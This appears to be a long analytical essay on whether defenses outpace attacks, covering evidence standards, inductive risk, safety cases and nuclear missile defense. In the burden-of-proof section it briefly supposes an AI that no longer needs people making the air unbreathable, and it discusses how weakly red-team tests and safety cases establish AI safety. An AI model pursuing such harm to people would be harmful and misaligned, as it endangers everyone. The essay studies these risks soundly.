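Relying on a mechanism without evidence that it produces the expected results can be worse than having no mechanism. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats in people who had survived heart attacks. These beats come before the heart has had time to fill, and they can turn into a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. Survivors who had them were more likely to die suddenly. Because the drugs suppressed the beats, many doctors expected the drugs to save lives.

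Researchers began the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in 1987 to find out whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack also prevent deaths. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), they recruited 2,309 patients and first tested whether the drugs suppressed each patient's extra beats. They then randomly assigned the 1,727 patients for whom a drug had worked to take either a drug or a placebo. This design favored the drugs because it excluded patients whose extra beats they had failed to suppress.

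After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0 percent). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on either drug and 26 among 743 on placebo. The researchers still didn't know how the drugs had killed people.

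The drug companies' earlier records on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of the harm, according to *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990). Some heart-attack survivors die whatever their doctors do, so without a fair comparison group it is hard to tell which deaths a drug caused.

The mechanism may have been less convincing than it looked. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) draws on Bennett Holman's finding that experts had disagreed about it all along. The cardiologist Bernard Lown, who promoted the theory that extra heartbeats lead to sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients with them needed treatment. By Holman's account, the American drug regulator and the companies held a conference to decide what evidence approval would require. Industry-friendly speakers dominated it, and the regulator agreed to accept proof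 that a drug suppressed extra beats, without requiring proof that patients lived longer.

If Holman is right, the mistake was to trust a chain of reasoning whose last step nobody had checked. The same mistake is easy to make with defenses, because the companies and agencies that build them also choose what to report. A security company can count the flaws it has fixed, and a missile agency can count the targets it has hit in tests. Like the extra heartbeats, these counts are stand-ins for the outcomes people care about, which are how many break-ins still happen and how many missiles would reach a city.

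### Results that didn't carry over

Good field results can also mislead people who don't know what produced them. Howick and colleagues describe a program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that gave mothers and small children extra food, health care and advice on nutrition. Independent surveys found that severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among the youngest children. A similar program in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Families there often ate the extra food in place of their usual food, and the program taught mothers about nutrition even though men did the shopping and mothers-in-law ran many of the households.

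Knowing the mechanism helps people decide when a result will apply in a new setting. Williamson gives the example of d-limonene, which causes cancer in male rats through a protein that only male rats have, so the cancer agency didn't extend the finding to people. The agency had no direct studies of people for another chemical, benzo[a]pyrene, but excellent evidence showed that the mechanism in animals also operates in humans, so it concluded that the chemical causes cancer in both.

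The philosopher Daniel Steel suggests comparing only the steps where two cases are most likely to differ, so that a forecaster needn't know everything about the new case. Howick and colleagues warn that this can still miss a mechanism nobody suspected, as happened with the heart drugs. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors later also stretched that trial's result too far by applying its warning to patients with other heart conditions, whom the trial hadn't studied.

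Attackers make the problem worse because they study a defense and try to change whatever made it work, whereas the families in Bangladesh weren't trying to defeat the nutrition program. A long record of successful defense gives attackers a reason to look for new methods.

A forecast that defense will outpace offense normally needs both a mechanism and results from the field. A trend may be enough to forecast next month's losses if little has changed. A general theory is weaker on its own because it doesn't specify what to measure. For example, it is generally true that defenders adapt, but that doesn't show they will overcome a particular threat without further action.

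### Seven tests

Someone who argues that a defense will outpace an attack should be able to answer these questions, and someone who expects the attack to win should be able to answer similar ones about it.

1. Which attack, by whom? A lock that stops a passing teenager from taking a bicycle may not stop a thief with an angle grinder. Whether "bicycle locks work" is true depends on the thief. It can also depend on the victim, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* looks specifically at organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses.

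2. By what steps does the defense stop it? Suppose a bank texts a code to the customer's phone at each login. A thief enters a stolen password, the bank sends the code, and the thief can't go on without it. Each step needs evidence. The weak one here is the last, because the thief can call the customer, pretend to be the bank and ask for the code.

3. What does the next attack cost against the next defense? Suppose a website pays $2 to check each suspicious account, and a fraudster can open a new one for 5 cents. For another $50, the fraudster can open 1,000 accounts, which will cost the site $2,000 to check. The site may be coping today, but it can't keep up this way against a fraudster with a serious budget.

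Marginal cost can also change with scale. The ratio R in *The Adversarial Discount* includes an "erosion premium", which equals the defender's investment times the fraction of the defense's effectiveness that one more unit of attack destroys. If that fraction is 2 percent, the premium is 0.2 when the defender has invested 10 units and 1.2 when the defender has invested 60. The second value alone puts R above 1, which favors the attacker. A small trial could therefore make a defense look cheaper than it would be in general use.

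4. What will the attacker do in reply? Chips in payment cards are hard to copy, so after banks introduced them, many fraudsters switched from making fake cards to using stolen card numbers online. A bank that counted only fake cards would have overestimated how much the chips helped.

5. What share of targets will be covered, and when? Suppose a software update stops an attack completely, and half of all machines have it after a week and 90 percent after three months. If attackers strike within the first week, at least half the machines are still exposed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that better AI defenses may not spread in time, because many organizations struggle with even basic security, while AI could carry out some attacks in minutes.

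6. What single fault would defeat every layer? A house with three good locks is easy to enter if all three spare keys are under the doormat. If each layer independently misses one attack in ten, all three miss only one in 1,000. But if a shared fault disables all of them 2 percent of the time, about 21 attacks in 1,000 get through.

7. What measurable result would show the claim false? It would be hard to disprove "customers will be safer". But a bank could disprove "fraud will cost us less than $1 per customer in 2028, even if attempts double" by adding up its losses.

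The measure of success has to be fixed in advance, because changing it can change which side seems to be winning. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. It found no statistically significant difference between attackers' and defenders' success under stricter measures that required defenders to keep their systems running. The paper calls this near-parity, but a real difference can also go undetected when there are few contests.

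Encryption does well on several of these tests as a defense against someone who intercepts messages. Strengthening it takes fewer resources than overcoming the added strength. Most websites already use it, and anyone who could read the messages without the key would disprove the claim that it protects them. It does less well on the tests of attackers' responses and shared faults, because attackers can go around it and one bug in a popular program can expose millions of people.

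### Defenses nobody could have named

The best objection to requiring a mechanism is that no one in 1970 could have named the defenses of 2020. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely over an open line, in 1976. The messenger RNA vaccines that protected people against Covid were decades away. Someone who required a mechanism in 1970 would have found none that could make banking over a public network safe, and might have concluded that it would never be safe.

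This is a serious objection, and Williamson's distinction supports part of it, because people can have evidence that some mechanism exists without knowing its details, as they did with aspirin. For defenses that nobody has invented yet, the evidence would be a record of how often defenders found an adequate answer to a new kind of attack, how long it took and how much they lost in the meantime. If they found one within two years in 15 of 20 comparable cases, a reasonable estimate of their chance of doing so next time would be about 75 percent.

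Such a record has to include the failures, which are easy to forget. In 1984, the American health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Forty years later, no vaccine had been approved. A list of successes would leave this case out, although scientists had identified the virus and knew what kind of defense they wanted.

The objection also excuses only some omissions. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have described how banks would protect online payments, but could have named the attack (theft over a network) and a result that would prove the forecast wrong, such as banks losing more than 1 percent of deposits a year to such theft. "Something will turn up" names neither an attack nor a result that would prove it wrong.

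How far a trend or theory can substitute for a mechanism depends on whether people can wait for defenses to improve. Banks could keep most of their business off the networks until the defenses were good enough, and they could make up their early losses. So in 1970 it would have been reasonable to expect safe online banking eventually, without knowing how it would work. Promising it by 1975 would have been much less reasonable, because that would have required evidence that a particular defense would be ready by then.

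Banks could survive the wait, but people facing a germ that could kill billions might not.

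## How much evidence is enough when failure could be catastrophic

Someone who believes that a defense will work can still be right not to depend on it. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, imagined a skater who puts the odds at four to one that the ice is thick enough. Those odds are good enough if the worst that can happen is a soaking, but not if falling in would mean drowning, even though the ice and the evidence are the same in both cases.

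People who say defense will win often don't specify whether they are stating a belief or recommending that others rely on it. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* describes a similar ambiguity when philosophers confidently dismiss the risks of AI. They might mean that the chance of disaster is negligible, or that people should ignore it even though it is not negligible.

### Accepting a claim or reporting its probability

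Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that the evidence needed to accept a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. We should demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers now call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk."

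Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves this. The amount of evidence needed to accept that "defense wins" similarly depends on how much harm would follow if the claim were wrong, so accepting it about plague takes more evidence than accepting it about graffiti.

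Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor who wants to give it to children needs to be surer of this than a vet who wants to give it to monkeys. If the scientist accepts or rejects the claim, the verdict may suit only one of them. Jeffrey thought the scientist should tell both how probable the claim is and let each decide what to do.

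Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 95 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95 percent. Jeffrey denied that scientists need to accept hypotheses of that kind either. But he admitted that his view had serious difficulties, such as the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities.

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Heather Douglas defends Rudner with a case in which values matter before anyone calculates a probability. In a study completed in 1978, researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years and examined slides of their livers. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups looked at the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Counting doubtful slides as cancerous could lead to needless regulation, while not counting them could leave people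 unprotected. Douglas thinks scientists can't choose well without considering which mistake is worse.

On the other side, Hatchwell renews Jeffrey's defense in *Individual values and inductive risk*, using theories of rational belief, and argues that letting values into science conflicts with principles of scientific ethics. A supporter of Jeffrey could also tell the dioxin researchers to report how many slides were doubtful.

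This works fairly well for defenses. Suppose a security company studies 1,000 attempted break-ins, of which 10 clearly succeeded and 30 are doubtful. If it reports a failure rate of 1 to 4 percent and explains the doubtful cases, a bakery and a hospital can each decide whether that is good enough. Douglas's problem remains, because someone still has to decide which cases are doubtful, but customers can see how much depends on that decision.

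### When to rely on a defense

Suppose a government is deciding whether to let anyone buy a machine that prints DNA. It would be relying on the country's defenses to stop a buyer from making and spreading a deadly germ. If the defenses hold, the country gains B in new medicines and other benefits. If they fail, it loses L. If the government forbids the sale, the country gains and loses nothing. Let p be the chance that the defenses fail. The expected gain from relying on them is

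(1 − p)B − pL

which is positive only if

p < B/(B + L).

If the loss would be 99 times the gain, the government should allow the sale only if the chance of failure is below 1 percent. A government that is 95 percent sure its defenses will hold can reasonably believe they will, but it should still forbid the sale.

Doctors have a rule of the same form. A doctor who can't do any more tests should treat a patient if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), where B is how much the treatment helps a sick person and H is how much it harms a healthy one (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018, *The threshold model revisited*). In medicine, the patient usually gets both the benefit and the harm. But a company that sells DNA printers might earn B if all goes well and lose at most 4B before going bankrupt. It would then accept up to a 20 percent chance of disaster, even if the public's limit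 was 1 percent.

Caution can have costs too. If forbidding the sale would also force useful laboratories to close, at a cost of C, the government should compare relying on its defenses with losing C. The threshold becomes

(B + C)/(B + L).

With C equal to 4B and L still equal to 99B, it rises from 1 percent to 5 percent.

The threshold also rises if people can recover from a failure. If a quick response would prevent 90 percent of the loss, L falls to 9.9B, and the government can accept a 9 percent chance of failure (ignoring C). If a failure would be permanent, the threshold applies to the whole time people rely on the defense. Keeping the total chance of failure below 1 percent over fifty years requires a yearly chance below about 1 in 5,000. After fifty years without a disaster, the upper limit on the yearly chance would still be about 300 times too high.

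Jeffrey pointed out that a skater can't arrange to fall only partway through the ice. Governments can often rely on a defense partially, but doing so doesn't automatically help. Selling half as many printers would leave the threshold unchanged if it halved both the gain and the possible loss. Selling them only to vetted laboratories might keep 40 percent of the gain with only 5 percent of the possible loss. In that case, the government should sell to everyone if the chance of failure is below about 0.6 percent, only to vetted laboratories if it is between 0.6 and 7.5 percent, and to no one if it is above 7.5 percent.

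The government could also look for more evidence first. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, calculated two thresholds for the probability of disease, between which doctors should test the patient. Suppose the government thinks its defenses have a 5 percent chance of being inadequate, and a drill would expose nine out of ten inadequate defenses without failing any adequate ones. If the defenses pass, that chance falls to about 0.5 percent, which is low enough to rely on them. If the government had started at 20 percent, passing would leave it at 2.4 percent, so it would need a better drill.

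These calculations assume that relying on a defense doesn't change its chance of failing. That may be false if attackers try harder to beat a defense once more people depend on it.

### Who has the burden of proof

A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle a question. Solum (1994), in *You Prove It! Why Should I?*, describes it as a device for dealing with uncertainty. Courts need one because they must reach a verdict even when nobody knows what happened.

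Tabarrok put the burden of proof on people who expect AI to upset a stable balance between offense and defense. Critics reply that past stability may not be a good guide to something new. Tabarrok suggested that the balance had been stable because attackers also have to defend themselves, but O'Keefe answered that an AI that no longer needed people to maintain it could make the air unbreathable with little danger to itself.

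Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that a claim of safety needs stronger evidence when failure would be more severe or harder to reverse. Because some AI disasters would be irreversible, Navaie puts the burden of proof on whoever says a system is safe.

Much of this dispute disappears once we separate the chance of failure from the highest chance we should accept. Past stability is a reason to think the chance of failure is lower, and novelty is a reason to think it is higher. The stakes are a reason to accept less risk. Someone could agree with Tabarrok that history makes a disaster unlikely, put the chance at 2 percent, and still think that is too high because no one should accept more than 1 percent.

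Some people would therefore stop arguing about the burden of proof and ask each side for the probability that a defense fails catastrophically. Suppose the defense is acceptable only if that probability is below 1 percent. An optimist who says 2 percent and a pessimist who says 30 percent would both reject it, even though their estimates are far apart. If they said 0.5 percent and 2 percent, their estimates would be much closer, but only the optimist would accept the defense.

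The main problem is that people can make up the numbers. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell wrote that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, replied that people need evidence before they assign even 1 percent to a bold claim about the future. Otherwise, anyone can name a scenario with enormous stakes, such as one in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, which Thorstad would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Yetter-Chappell answered that the 1 percent only illustrated how expected value works, and that the scenarios people actually worry about are far more credible.

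Thorstad is right that high stakes aren't evidence that a disaster is likely, but a very low estimate needs support too. Suppose an engineer calculates that a defense has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance the calculation contains a serious mistake, and that the defense has a 20 percent chance of failing if it does. The overall chance of failure is then about 0.2 percent, or 2,000 times the engineer's figure. The designers of the 1954 American bomb made a mistake of this kind about lithium.

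### When the precautionary principle forbids caution

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they are certain it will happen. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version is hard to object to, because few people wait for certainty before they buy insurance. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe.

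The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects mainly that the strong versions of the precautionary principle can forbid every option, including caution. Allowing DNA printers might lead to an engineered pandemic, but forbidding them might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a natural one. Nobody can show that either choice is safe, so a government that applied the principle consistently could choose neither.

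One could try to save the strong principle by applying it only to the worst or least reversible outcome. That helps when one choice's risks are plainly greater, as when the choice is between possible extinction and a slower economy. But when both choices could lead to a pandemic, the government still has to estimate how likely and how bad each outcome is.

Sometimes no one can make those estimates. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Jeffrey called this "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", since someone who follows it acts as if nature were an intelligent enemy. He accepted that such caution might sometimes be wise, but said there was no account of when.

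Planning for the worst case seems reasonable against a real attacker, because a burglar, unlike a storm, might wait until the guard is asleep. But a burglar has limited time and tools, so a defender should prepare for the worst that a plausible attacker could do, which may be much less than the worst anyone can imagine.

### How engineers argue that something is safe

Aircraft designers aim for catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, according to Navaie. They can't show this by flying planes and counting crashes, because they would need about three billion hours without a catastrophe by the rule of three. A fleet of 1,000 planes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to reach that total.

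In high-risk industries, engineers often write a safety case instead. They state a claim, argue for it and give evidence for each step, and then independent reviewers look for mistakes. For example, the claim might be that a plane will almost never lose its steering. The argument is that the plane has two separate hydraulic systems and can fly with either one. The evidence is that each system fails about once in 100,000 hours, so if the failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours.

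A reviewer might then ask whether one accident could cut both sets of pipes. If that happens in only one of every 1,000 hydraulic failures, the plane will lose both systems about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. In 1989, an engine in the tail of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart, and the debris disabled all three of the plane's hydraulic systems. More than 110 people died in the crash landing at Sioux City, Iowa.

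Navaie notes that nuclear regulators also require several layers of protection and want an analysis of how uncertain the risk estimates are, because the true risk could be much higher than a single best guess.

The quality of a safety case depends on the people who challenge it. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review later found that many of the people who prepared its safety case had treated it as paperwork, because they already assumed the plane was safe after thirty years of Nimrod flights.

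People could easily make the same mistake with AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of inferring that a new language model is safe because it does at least as well on safety tests as earlier versions that people have used safely for over a year. That inference depends on how well the tests represent what people will do with the new model.

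Clean test results can also be weak evidence about rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares the hypothesis that a system causes harm at an unacceptable rate with the hypothesis that it causes harm half as often. If the unacceptable rate is once in 10,000 uses and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, 1,000 tests without any harm lower the probability that the rate is unacceptable only from 50 percent to about 49 percent. If one of those tests had caused harm, the probability would have risen to about 66 percent.

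### When someone wants the defense to fail

A safety case for a defense against attackers can keep the same basic parts, and answers to the seven tests would make a good outline for one. The failure probabilities are harder to carry over. Multiplying the failure rates of an aircraft's two hydraulic systems can estimate the small chance that both fail by accident in the same hour, but not the chance that a saboteur cuts both. Navaie doesn't propose the one-in-a-billion target for AI, partly because researchers lack the accident records and well-defined types of failure needed to make such a figure meaningful.

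An attacker can turn a defense to his advantage, as has happened in aviation. After hijackers took over four planes on September 11, 2001, airlines installed reinforced cockpit doors to keep attackers out. In March 2015, a Germanwings copilot waited until the captain had left the cockpit, then locked the door. The door worked as designed and kept the captain out while the copilot flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

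The evidence for a defense should include attempts to beat it by people who have at least as much skill, money and inside knowledge as the expected attackers. They should be free to change their methods after each failure, since real attackers will. Test results also go out of date. If a new tool lets attackers try 1,000 times as many methods, an earlier test may no longer justify relying on the defense.

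This kind of independent checking seems to be rare in AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Navaie examined a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. Because the sample is small, the share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 percent, the upper end of Navaie's 95 percent confidence interval.

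## Nuclear missile defense: does the defense survive the attacker's reply?

In 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program that aimed to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight, partly with lasers and other weapons in space. In a speech in Philadelphia on February 20, 1985, his arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, set out the US government's three conditions for building a defense against nuclear missiles. The defense had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost-effective at the margin", which means that stopping one more missile had to cost less than it cost the attacker to add that missile.

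### Why Nitze asked about the next missile

Reagan wanted both SDI and deep cuts in nuclear weapons, and his officials struggled to explain how the two fit together. A week after the speech, Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam called this "the central problem" in a private note, which appears in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech. The Soviets argued that SDI would force them to build more missiles. According to Arms Control Wonk (2010), Nitze and Secretary of State George Shultz needed the criteria to secure the cuts.

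Suppose a new missile costs the Soviet Union $20 million. If the United States can stop it for $10 million, building more missiles is a waste of money, and the Soviets have a reason to accept arms cuts. If stopping it costs $100 million, the Soviets can cancel every $100 million of defense with $20 million of offense. The defense must also be able to survive an attack, because an enemy that can easily destroy it has a reason to strike first.

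The cost condition makes sense even though a city is worth far more than $100 million, because the defender would have to pay another $100 million for every missile the attacker added.

People disagreed about how the cost of the defense would compare with the cost of countering it, and neither side of the debate could point to a finished system. In 1985, the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that Soviet countermeasures would cost more and work less well than critics claimed. It quoted a Soviet source who put the cost of countermeasures at only 1 to 2 percent of the cost of the defense.

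In 1987, a panel of the American Physical Society, the main US organization of physicists, published a study of the lasers and particle beams that SDI was developing. The panel concluded that every candidate needed at least a 100-fold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defense. Even in the best case, learning whether such weapons could work and survive would take a decade or more of research. So nobody could yet say whether they met Nitze's first two conditions, let alone the third.

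The panel didn't study interceptor rockets, which SDI's managers came to favor. But the government never showed that any version of SDI met all three conditions. The Clinton administration ended the program in 1993, after the country had spent about $30 billion on it. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, so the end of SDI doesn't prove that a defense was impossible.

### Decoys and salvos

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) burns its engines for three to five minutes, and its warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes before falling to its target in less than a minute. The existing US homeland defense tries to hit the warhead while it coasts, because that phase lasts longest. But space has no air to slow light objects, so a decoy as light as a balloon can travel alongside a heavy warhead. An attacker can release decoys that look like warheads to radar and heat sensors,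 and a defender who can't tell them apart has to shoot at all of them.

The United States has 44 of these interceptors, in Alaska and California. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), the military would probably fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead. At four each, 44 interceptors are enough for 11 objects, so one missile that released a warhead and ten convincing decoys could use up all of them. North Korea hasn't shown any decoys in tests of its long-range missiles, although US intelligence agencies think it has probably developed some.

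Hitting the missile while its engines are still burning avoids this problem, because the warhead and decoys are still on board. But the interceptor has to be close by. Interceptors in orbit can pass over any country, though at any moment most of them are too far away. The American Physical Society estimates that the United States would need at least 400 in orbit to engage one of North Korea's liquid-fueled ICBMs, and about 4,000 to engage ten launched together. North Korea has also tested a solid-fueled ICBM whose engines burn out sooner. If it launched ten of those at once, the defense would need about 16,000 interceptors, about 40 times as many as for one liquid-fueled missile.

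These estimates assume that the interceptors fire almost automatically. If commanders had 30 seconds to decide, a defense against ten liquid-fueled missiles would need 5,500 interceptors and cost $100 billion to $180 billion to deploy. That is $10 billion to $18 billion for each attacking missile, which might cost $20 million to build. The American Physical Society rounds the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's to 1,000 to 1. Cheaper rockets and satellites might cut the defender's cost by a factor of ten or more, but a tenfold cut would still leave a ratio of at least 50 to 1.

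The American economy is roughly 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, so the United States could perhaps keep up even if it had to spend $1,000 on defense for every dollar North Korea spent on missiles. Both countries would then be spending about the same share of their income. The United States has no such economic advantage over China.

### Patriot and the falling success rate

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud missiles with ordinary explosives at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The United States defended both countries with Patriot, a system originally designed to shoot down aircraft. On February 15, President George H. W. Bush told workers at the Patriot factory that the system had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds.

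After the Gulf War, the Army told Congress that Patriot had succeeded against more than 80 percent of the Scuds it engaged in Saudi Arabia and more than 50 percent in Israel. In April 1992, it lowered these figures to 70 and 40 percent. That September, Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, reported that only about 9 percent of engagements were supported by the strongest evidence that Patriot had destroyed a warhead. A House committee concluded that there was little evidence that Patriot had hit "more than a few" Scuds.

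The 9 percent is the share of engagements for which the Army had strong evidence that Patriot succeeded, so the true success rate could have been higher. The auditors' main point was that the data to determine that rate didn't exist. The dispute was also partly about what "intercepted" meant. An Army general told Congress that when Bush used the word, he meant that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths in the sky. That could happen without stopping the warhead from exploding, which is what matters to people under attack.

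Iraqi engineers had altered their Scuds to fly farther, and many of the missiles broke up on the way down. The pieces acted as unintended decoys, making it harder for Patriot to find the warhead.

Later defenses have done much better. When Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, roughly half failed on their own. The American Physical Society's figures suggest that Israel and the United States stopped 60 to 80 percent of the rest. This defense succeeded because the missiles that got through did little damage to the air bases they hit. It would have been catastrophic if the same share of nuclear missiles aimed at cities had gotten through.

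### Tests against a target that cooperates

The homeland interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests from 1999 to 2024, according to the American Physical Society. Planners scripted these tests to succeed. In every successful test, they chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. When they included decoys, they made the decoys much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor in advance to tell them apart by that difference. Only two tests used ICBM-range targets, and none used several attacking missiles at once.

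Scripted tests, in which the target behaves as the defender expects, are weak evidence of how often interceptors would hit their targets in a war. An enemy would choose the hour, the number of missiles and the decoys to make the defense fail. Easy tests are still a reasonable way to begin, because engineers need to know that an interceptor can hit anything at all.

The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, which runs the tests, also has a reason to keep them easy. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, and the agency hopes that successful tests will persuade other countries that missiles aren't worth buying. A hard test that failed would undermine that message, even if engineers learned more from it.

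Government officials view the system more favorably. The Missile Defense Agency disputed an earlier version of the physicists' findings, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). In 2024, the Pentagon's independent testing office concluded that the system, with all its planned sensors, had shown it could defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The physicists quote this conclusion and agree that the system may provide some defense against the simplest attacks. They mainly disagree with optimists about how long attacks will stay that simple.

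### Forty interceptors against ten warheads

Suppose an enemy launches ten warheads without decoys, and the United States fires four interceptors at each. If each interceptor independently has a 50 percent chance of hitting, the chance that a given warhead gets through is

0.5⁴ = 6.25 percent.

The chance of stopping all ten is

(1 − 0.0625)¹⁰ ≈ 52 percent.

Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance of a common-cause failure that lets at least one warhead through. The chance of stopping all ten falls to 0.9 × 52 percent, or about 47 percent.

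Patriot had a fault of this kind. Its computer measured time slightly wrong, and the error grew the longer the system ran. On February 25, 1991, a battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for more than 100 hours, so it looked for an incoming Scud in the wrong part of the sky. It never fired, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers. Extra interceptors would have made no difference. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

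In the example, firing ten interceptors instead of four at each warhead would raise the chance of stopping all ten warheads from 52 to 99 percent if the interceptors failed independently. With the common-cause failure, no number of interceptors could raise that chance above 90 percent.

The test record leaves the hit rate very uncertain. Even if the tests were realistic, 11 hits in 20 attempts would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 32 to 77 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. That range makes an enormous difference to the result:

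| Chance that each interceptor hits | Chance that a given warhead gets through | Chance of stopping all ten | With a 10% chance of common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 21% | 9% | 8% |
| 50% | 6% | 52% | 47% |
| 55% | 4% | 66% | 59% |
| 77% | 0.3% | 97% | 88% |

Whether these numbers are good enough depends on the goal. With a 50 percent hit rate and no common-cause failure, an average of 0.6 warheads would get through instead of ten, which could save millions of lives. But a president who attacked North Korea, counting on the shield to stop its reply, would accept about an even chance of losing at least one city.

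### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a defense against missile attacks from any country, including Russia and China. The program, now called Golden Dome, would add interceptors in space to those on the ground. That May, Trump said it would cost $175 billion and take three years.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system fulfilling the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with space interceptors accounting for 60 percent. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that CBO assumed 7,800 interceptors, enough to engage ten ICBMs launched almost at once. They would cost $22 million each and last five years, so the military would have to replace nearly 1,600 every year. That comes to 780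 interceptors, or about $17 billion before any replacements, for each missile in the salvo. This is close to the physicists' figure, although CBO designed a different system.

Even then, CBO thinks a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack could overwhelm the system. It also warns that the system could "fully engage" a smaller attack and still not "fully defeat" it, Breaking Defense reported.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, says CBO estimated the cost of a different system from the one he is building, which he expects to cost $185 billion. He may be right, since CBO had to work from the president's order rather than the Pentagon's plans. But outsiders have had little chance to check. *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that CBO received its first briefing from Guetlein's office only five days before a Senate hearing on September 29.

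A narrower goal may explain part of the difference. In September, Guetlein said the priority was to stop an attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on U.S. leaders. The first stage, due in 2028, would mainly connect existing defenses, and newer technologies would follow by 2035, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the space interceptors, and flight tests are due to start in 2027.

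DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported that the first large tests of the program focused on software and on the links between sensors and weapons. The program's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said in November that the command system had "passed with flying colors", but the Pentagon has released few details. That month, Senate appropriators proposed requiring an independent cost estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

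The best case for Golden Dome relies on these narrower goals. If someone launched a single missile by accident or without orders, four interceptors with a 50 percent hit rate would stop a lone warhead about 94 percent of the time. Nobody would have timed the launch to beat them, though the missile might still carry decoys. An enemy hoping to kill the country's leaders with two or three missiles would have to send many more, which would make surprise harder and retaliation more certain. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* adds that defenses deter attacks and give leaders time and options in a crisis.

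This is a good argument for a limited defense, even an imperfect one. It is a much weaker argument that defense will outpace offense, because it depends on the attack staying small. CBO suggests that Golden Dome might deter small raids but encourage an enemy to launch a large attack instead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

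### Why no one has attacked since 1945

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Nagasaki in August 1945. These 81 years are weak evidence that missile defenses work, because the United States had almost no defense against long-range missiles for nearly three-quarters of them. That period lasted until 2004, apart from a few months in the 1970s.

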